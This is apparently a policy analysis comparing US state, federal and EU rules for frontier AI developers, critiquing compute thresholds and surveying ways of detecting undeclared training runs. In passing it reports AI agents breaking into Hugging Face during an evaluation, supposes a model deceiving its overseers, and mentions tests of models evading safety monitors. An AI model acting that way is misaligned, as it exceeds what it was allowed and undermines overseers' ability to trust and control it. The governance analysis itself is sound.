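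The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and that list could be more informative than the statements. Unless a company files out of caution, its presence on the list implies that it has trained, or started training, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in revenue. From 2027, the public should therefore have an official indication of which companies exceed the thresholds, though not which of their models do. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, and it could conceivably use that power to ask for compute figures.

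New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter than California's, and it can start earlier. Suppose that on a Monday an engineer at a large developer finds strong evidence in logs that a frontier model has deceived its overseers in a dangerous way, and the company confirms it eleven days later. New York gives the company 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so its report is probably due that Thursday. In California, the company has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and it could argue that it didn't discover the incident until it confirmed the deception.

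Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the law as a significant step beyond those of the other two states because it requires an annual independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests and the same 72-hour deadline. It also requires a disclosure statement like New York's and protects whistleblowers. The statement is due from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit from 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from 2027 with the rest of the Act. That is a year before Illinois requires the framework that a large developer's report is supposed to draw on.

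The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, not whether the model is safe. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. But the auditor gets unredacted material and has to assess the company's internal controls, which neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to do. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so they may see less than the auditor does.

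| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Other tests | Model for the EU market; smaller models by designation | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Same revenue test; a link to New York | Same revenue test |
| Main recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
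| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Outside check | Evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Confidential | Trade secrets and most of what the AI Office receives | Incident, internal-use and employee reports | Incident and internal-use reports | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports |

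The New York and Illinois laws do not cover a government's own projects, because both define the "person" who owes these duties as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three laws may also be temporary, because, according to CSIS, the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and asked Congress to override them with a light national framework.

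### Federal access before release

The Trump administration's scheme applies to models based on their cyber capabilities rather than the compute used to train them. President Trump established it on 2 June 2026 by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to a summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified benchmark of how well models carry out cyber operations. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

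A developer can calculate its own training compute, but because this test is secret, it has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The rest of the scheme is also hard to assess from outside. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

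Conner's title calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, and developers may find it hard to refuse. According to CSIS, ten days after the order the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS also reports that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have separate agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate models before public release. Testing a model can reveal more than reading the developer's summary of its own tests. But the access comes after training, when the weights exist and someone could steal them, and the order's timetable does not help with a model that the developer never plans to release.

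### Who has to report what

| Regime | That the project exists | Its compute | Safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked) | Yes, from the planning stage | That the run exceeds the line; total power of large clusters | Yes, including test results |
| EU AI Act | Yes, usually before or during training | Yes, in the same notice | Yes, mostly around release |
| California | No separate report | No | Yes, at release; quarterly for internal use |
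| New York, from 2027 | The developer only | No | As in California |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The developer only | No | As in California, plus an audit from 2028 |
| Federal framework of 2026 | Voluntary, after training | Not the trigger | Voluntary access to the model |

The American states all use compute to decide which developers must report, but none requires developers to report their compute. They ask for the information that is most useful for judging a company's safety work but hardest to verify. A compute figure is less useful for judging safety but easier for outsiders to check. Of the laws in the table that still apply, only the EU's routinely gives a regulator both kinds of information.

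A state can still learn of a project indirectly. A company may mention a coming model in a quarterly summary or announce it to investors, or an employee may contact the attorney general. None of these is a duty to declare the training run, so a monitoring body that depends on them cannot treat a lack of news as evidence that no run is taking place.

### One model in Europe and California

Quillback, the fictional company from the earlier sections, has offices in California, customers in Europe and $2 billion in revenue. In March it approves a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its largest so far. At the speeds used earlier, the run needs about 8,700 chips for 100 days.

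Quillback has two weeks to notify the Commission, because it now knows that the model will pass 10²⁵. By early April the Commission knows that the project exists, who is running it and roughly how much compute it will use. It may not know where the chips are, since Quillback can show that it meets the condition without giving an address. Quillback does not have to report the run to California. The run is below 10²⁶ and Quillback has never trained anything larger, so it isn't a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue.

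Over the summer, Quillback's testers find that the model is good at breaking into computer networks. EU law requires the company to assess and reduce that risk, and if Quillback has signed the Code of Practice, it also sends the AI Office a report on the model around its release in October. California's SB 53 does not require a transparency report for this model, so there Quillback can publish the result, summarise it or leave it out.

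A thief copies the model's weights in December. Under the Code, Quillback has five days to report the theft to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach. It doesn't have to report the theft to California, because the model is below California's threshold. If the model were above it, Quillback would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury.

Suppose instead that Quillback had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP the year before. It would then be a large frontier developer, required to publish a framework and send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. But those duties concern its frontier models, so the smaller model would still need no transparency report, and SB 53 would only encourage Quillback to report incidents involving it. The main new way for the state to learn about the smaller model would be through the company's safety staff, whom the law would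 protect if they warned the attorney general about it.

Further training could also bring the model under California's law. If Quillback uses another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. Quillback would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the new version. The state would see the test summaries but not the compute figure.

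The EU would know much less if Quillback had never intended to sell the model in Europe. The AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, and one of its recitals excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to any product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If Quillback had planned from the start to keep the model for its own engineers in California, it could have trained a model that was good at breaking into networks, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without having to tell either authority that the project existed.

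## Whether a compute threshold picks out the dangerous projects

The argument for a compute threshold runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a highly capable AI system can do severe harm.
2. A highly capable model needs a great deal of training compute.
3. Few projects use that much compute.
4. A threshold therefore catches the dangerous projects and spares the rest.

A compute threshold can fail to pick out the dangerous projects in two ways. If danger doesn't require high capability, or high capability doesn't require much compute, some dangerous projects will fall below the threshold. If many projects use enough compute to reach the threshold, it will also cover many harmless ones.

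Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed the second premise in 2024, arguing that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. No model had then reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could check it against real models. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

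### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Anthropic provided better evidence on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said the same, and that outside estimates had assumed far more compute. According to backslashN, the totals include reinforcement learning, so a narrow way of counting doesn't explain the low figures.

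Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, but it could release most of its models without a transparency report.

Public estimates show a similar pattern. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the top seven all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, with none from Anthropic. However, about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading models.

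Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also argued that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left a real incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lower threshold might have brought the model under the law, but the break-in might still not have been reportable in California, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly.

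### The falling cost of a capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6ᵗ

For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the chips from the earlier worked example, that gives:

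| | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |

At this rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. If a model only just crosses California's threshold today, an equally capable one could by then be trained with compute just under the EU's threshold.

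The sixfold figure is a general rate, and the compute needed for a particular skill may fall faster or more slowly. Not every developer gets the full gain, because companies keep some of their methods secret. But other evidence also points to a large role for algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that they account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Multiplying that by a sixfold efficiency gain gives about 26-fold a year, and efficiency contributes about 55% of this on a logarithmic scale.

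A defender of thresholds can accept all these numbers. Large developers also benefit from better algorithms, and they have the most chips, so they should usually reach a dangerous capability first. The threshold would cover them then, and regulators would have some time to prepare before smaller projects caught up. Suppose that matching GPT-6 Astra at its release required at least the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to match it falls sixfold a year, it reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 15 months and 10²⁵ after about two and a half years.

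That is a fair amount of warning, but it depends on the pioneer being large. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, which weakens that assumption. Nesov is less worried about the most dangerous capabilities. He guesses that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the new methods of 2026 might cut that to a third, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. But another year of similar progress would put such a model well under 10²⁶.

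### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

The second premise rested on experience with pre-training, where larger runs produced better models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a later shift, in which developers applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pre-trained models. This produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which were much better at hard mathematics and software tasks.

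Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes from OpenAI's own data that its pre-training results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after the pre-training stage and from the switch to reasoning models.

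Most threshold laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses a lot of it will see its total rise. This answers part of the objection, but the total is still a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, because two models with the same total can now differ a great deal. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared and was unlikely to have crossed 10²⁶ operations.

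Training compute does not include the computation that a finished model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they generate more reasoning before answering. A model with 20 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10¹³ operations and 100,000 tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁵. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the model's training compute stays the same. A company can also run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

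Using AI models heavily also takes many chips, so a rule about large clusters, like the one in the 2023 executive order, could catch some of that use. The later state laws don't include such a rule.

### Danger from small or specialised models

The first premise also has exceptions, such as the DNA models for which the 2023 order set a much lower threshold. A separate threshold works when lawmakers already know which subject is dangerous, but they have to set one for each subject.

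A combination of models is harder to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous, non-public biological data. The developer also has a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. Neither is especially alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model as a reference work. A compute threshold might cover only the agent, and someone who tested it alone would find that it lacked the dangerous knowledge.

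Some risks do not come from a model's abilities. A developer might guard its training methods so badly that a foreign government steals them, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages a safety system. These examples are hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence against thresholds than Anthropic's figures for real models, but they suggest that a regulator should ask about more than the model that crossed the threshold.

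### How many projects cross the line

A threshold can also cover too many projects. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI forecast that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030, and argues that lawmakers intended to cover only a handful.

Two hundred models could come from fewer than two hundred companies, since a single developer may release several a year. The projection may also be too high if outside estimates overstate other companies' training compute as much as they overstated Anthropic's. Still, chips are getting cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford a training run of this size.

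The leading laboratories don't own most of the chips even now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the other 12 million could carry out about 400 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each lasting 100 days. In practice they couldn't all be used this way, because Google and Meta hold a large share, many chips serve customers, and the rest are scattered across sites that cannot easily train one model together. But very large runs are rare partly because the owners of these chips use them for other things, and those owners could decide to use them for very large runs instead.

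A fixed compute threshold misses efficient frontier models in 2026, and by 2030 it may cover many ordinary models.

### What a first filter has to do

Many defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, want to use them only as a first filter. If a harmless project exceeds the threshold, the developer files a report, testers find nothing alarming, and the regulator moves on. But a dangerous project below the threshold is never tested, so nobody corrects the filter's mistake.

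A first filter should therefore err on the side of covering too many projects, with duties light enough to make that tolerable. California, New York and Illinois have instead set high thresholds and attached fairly heavy duties to them, at least for large companies.

Defenders also expect lawmakers to update the threshold. The EU is better equipped to do this. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and that the AI Act names gains in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by six every year to keep covering that capability.

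Whether a compute threshold should fall over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address, and a single threshold can't suit both known dangers and new ones. A model that helps someone make a known pathogen is about as dangerous no matter what the newest models can do, so the threshold for that risk has to fall as the compute needed to train such a model falls. If the concern is abilities that no model has yet shown, the threshold can rise with the size of the largest training runs, where such abilities will probably appear first.

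### A lower line at 10²⁵

Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A rival whose models already use more than 10²⁶ would have no new duties.

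David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump picked as a White House adviser on AI, objects to a draft federal bill with a compute threshold of 10²⁵. He attributes the draft to Anthropic and warns that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

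Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But adding a test of company size would answer much of his objection. Under a test like California's $500 million revenue threshold, a start-up with few sales could train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and still avoid the main duties. Anthropic's recommendation was for large developers in any case.

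Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for this proposal. At the sixfold rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 15 months of progress.

### Spending by the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to developers rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law can then address everything a covered developer does at the frontier, including its security, its small models and its private use of unreleased models.

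They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

A test based on a company's spending also avoids two problems with counting training compute. First, if models keep learning after release and all the compute used to run them counts as training compute, almost any popular model will eventually cross the threshold. Second, a developer might use a large model to find a better design, then use that design to train a small but powerful successor. The successor owes its abilities to a model above the threshold, but its own training compute is low. The spending test covers the developer in both cases.

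A spending threshold has accounting problems too, since companies would have to separate research on general-purpose AI from their other spending. Its larger weakness is that it could miss an efficient newcomer. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for 14 such runs, before salaries and experiments. A company could therefore train a frontier model and stay well under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept missing some of these companies in return for sparing start-ups, and they wrote when frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. As training gets cheaper, their test will also miss more of them.

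### Capability tests

Lawmakers could base the trigger on what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The EU already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

Defining the category by comparison with the newest models keeps it small. But when better models appear, last year's best model drops out, even though it can do as much damage as before. A fixed list of dangerous abilities avoids this problem, provided that experts can agree on the list and on how to test for each ability.

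Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they can agree yet, and point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability would also bring itself under regulation, so it has a reason not to look. A compute or spending trigger avoids that incentive because it applies whatever the tests find. This is a good argument for using capability tests once a project is under scrutiny. It is less persuasive against tests that a regulator runs on models below the threshold, because the developer doesn't decide whether those tests happen.

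### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki would base common limits for developers partly on pretraining loss, a measure that sits between compute and capability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average surprise at the token that actually follows:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so it has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. At a loss of 0.904, perplexity is about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

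Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from learning to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, whereas a count of operations measures only compute. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate and takes less than eight months at the new one. However, Mowshowitz notes that the test used only a small amount of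 text.

Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. For the first objection he used OpenAI's loss figures, together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

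| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A monitoring body therefore has good reason to examine a model with a very low loss, but no reason to clear a model because its loss is high.

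Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the second objection with a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Honest companies also get different numbers because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any shared limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set.

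Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies under the limit would keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run. Those methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit was lifted. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes a similar concern in Anthropic's reply. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because even a temporary limit would provide more time, and developers could improve the standard later.

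Kaplan prefers to combine three measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have auditors inside the companies check them. These measures cover more of what matters than loss does, but an outsider would need much more access to verify them than to confirm a chip rental.

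### Combined triggers and SB 27

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a compute test with a spending test. It would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but also describe its loopholes.

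Such a developer could use only a certain share of its compute for frontier research. After changing a model's weights, it would also have to wait before using the model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

Both rules exempt models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to use these models for their research. They think a new model under the threshold could probably already outperform the older, larger ones that a delay of several months would allow. The sixfold rate only partly supports this. At that rate, six months of progress is equivalent to about 2.4 times as much compute, so a new model at 10²⁵ would match a six-month-old one at 2.4 × 10²⁵, but not one at 10²⁶. Their prediction requires faster progress than Ho and colleagues estimated. OpenAI's recent loss figures are one sign that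 progress may be faster, although larger training runs also reduce loss.

The spending test has a similar gap. It counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could reduce its qualifying spending by moving work to smaller models. The company could also leave the research to start-ups that use its models but are not subject to the limits, and benefit if it learned of their discoveries.

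| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | The largest training runs | Most Claude models of 2026 | Frequent revision |
| 10²⁵ operations | More of the efficient frontier models | Still more efficient successors | Reaches start-ups unless it has a size test |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Everything a large developer does | Frontier models from cheaper projects | Deciding which spending counts |
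| Capability tests | Capable models of any size | Models that nobody tests properly | Expert testing, often late in training |
| Pretraining loss | Strong pre-trained models | Gains from reinforcement learning | A shared test set and auditors |
| SB 27's two tests | Large developers with large models | Companies that meet only one test | Detailed accounts of research and compute |

Suppose that Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, spends $600 million a year on AI research and uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. A 10²⁵ threshold would cover the model, but a 10²⁶ threshold or a $1 billion spending test would not. SB 27 would not cover it either, because Quillback meets only one of the two conditions.

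A much larger rival spends $5 billion a year, mostly on big models, and trains a model equally skilled at hacking with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model falls below both compute thresholds. A spending test and SB 27 would both cover the company, but SB 27 lets it use this small model for research without waiting.

Lawmakers could instead cover any developer that meets either condition. That would include Quillback and its rival, but Sacks's complaint would apply again, since a start-up could qualify with one $7 million training run. They could answer it by requiring little of a developer that meets only the compute test, perhaps just a short notice that the model exists, and reserving audits and research limits for companies that spend heavily or whose models do badly in testing. A team that spent $50 million and trained its model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations would meet neither condition, so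 it would still not have to give notice, even if the model were very good at breaking into networks.

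## Finding projects that nobody has declared

A developer that keeps a large training run secret still has to buy or rent chips, power and cool them, and employ people who know about the run. Somebody outside the project, such as a chip maker, a utility or a planning office, usually has a record of this. A monitoring body can search for undeclared projects by collecting these records, but thousands of ordinary businesses leave the same kinds of records.

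| Signal | Who holds the data | Smallest project it can show | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers, server firms, resellers | A few chips, if every reseller keeps records | Any company that buys AI chips |
| Chip location | Chip makers and exporters | A single chip | An honest resale or move |
| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies | A large rental from one provider | Running a chatbot, designing drugs |
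| Electricity | Utilities | Perhaps 26 kilowatts, with good meter data | Cold storage, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges |
| Satellite images | Satellite companies and states | About 10 megawatts | Other data centres, some factories |
| Infrared images | Satellite and drone operators | Unclear | Anything that gives off heat |
| Permits and hiring | Local governments, job sites | A large building or team | An ordinary data centre or software firm |
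| Whistleblowers | Staff and contractors | Any size | A mistaken or malicious report |
| Intelligence | State agencies | Unknown to the public | Lawful secret work |
| A sudden capable model | Anyone who can test it | Any size, once released | Efficient training |

### Chip sales and registries

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. A registry like the one Belfield proposes could therefore start at the factory, giving each chip an identity number and recording every change of owner. Seven of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but nobody has built one on that scale.

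Public estimates fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the earlier example, they could carry out about 34 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The real danger is probably much smaller, because many of these chips must be spread among firms doing ordinary work.

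A monitoring body could ask for old invoices to trace chips that have already been sold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. They expect this to give some assurance even against secret state programmes, because these have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

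But a sales record shows only where a chip went first. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes that remark and cites a March 2026 news report that prosecutors had charged three men with smuggling advanced AI chips into China.

### Location checks

A chip could also report where it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method based on response times. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

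d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers together can narrow this down to a region. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it from the chip could answer from somewhere else.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do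 it, but never put this in writing. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, announced in December 2025, already lets customers monitor their own chips. The tool could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The House's annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress is on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose which kind, with "periodic" on-site audits as one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise,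 rightly objects that audits should be random, because an owner who knows the date can prepare.

The bill leaves a larger gap in finding undeclared projects because it covers only chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. An American firm could install 30,000 chips in Ohio without any location check.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer that rents chips from a cloud company may not appear in any sales record, but the cloud company knows who is paying. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) proposed that data centres able to train frontier models should carry out "Know Your Customer" checks, like those at banks, on anyone using large amounts of compute. The size of a rental, like a site's total capacity, shows the largest run the customer could carry out, but not whether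 the customer is training a model.

Governments have done little to require these checks. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that the United States required reports on large foreign cloud jobs, but President Trump revoked the underlying order four months later. The state and EU laws described earlier place their duties on developers, not on the cloud companies that supply them. Cloud companies may still check their customers for their own reasons, but regulators can't count on receiving the results.

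### Electricity

Training runs use power day and night. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) looks for this pattern using the load factor, a site's average load divided by its peak. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's is close to 1. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips, about the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities hold the meter data, and about 85% of commercial meters in the United States already record use at least hourly.

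Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They think a steady load of 100 kilowatts blends in with those of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Parshall's case depends on how many of those customers have a load as flat as a training site's, and his two sources differ widely on this. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a simulation of the national building stock, about eight of 492,000 did. Inspectors would have about 3,700 harmless buildings to check at the first rate and about eight at the second. The measured buildings are a convenience sample and the others are simulated, so the true number could be anywhere in that range.

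Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and used the difference to locate the theft. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to the power draw of 16 AI chips. However, this method would not find a covert AI project that pays for its power, because the customer's meter would record what the project uses. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records, and Parshall leaves such sites for later work.

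### Satellite and infrared images

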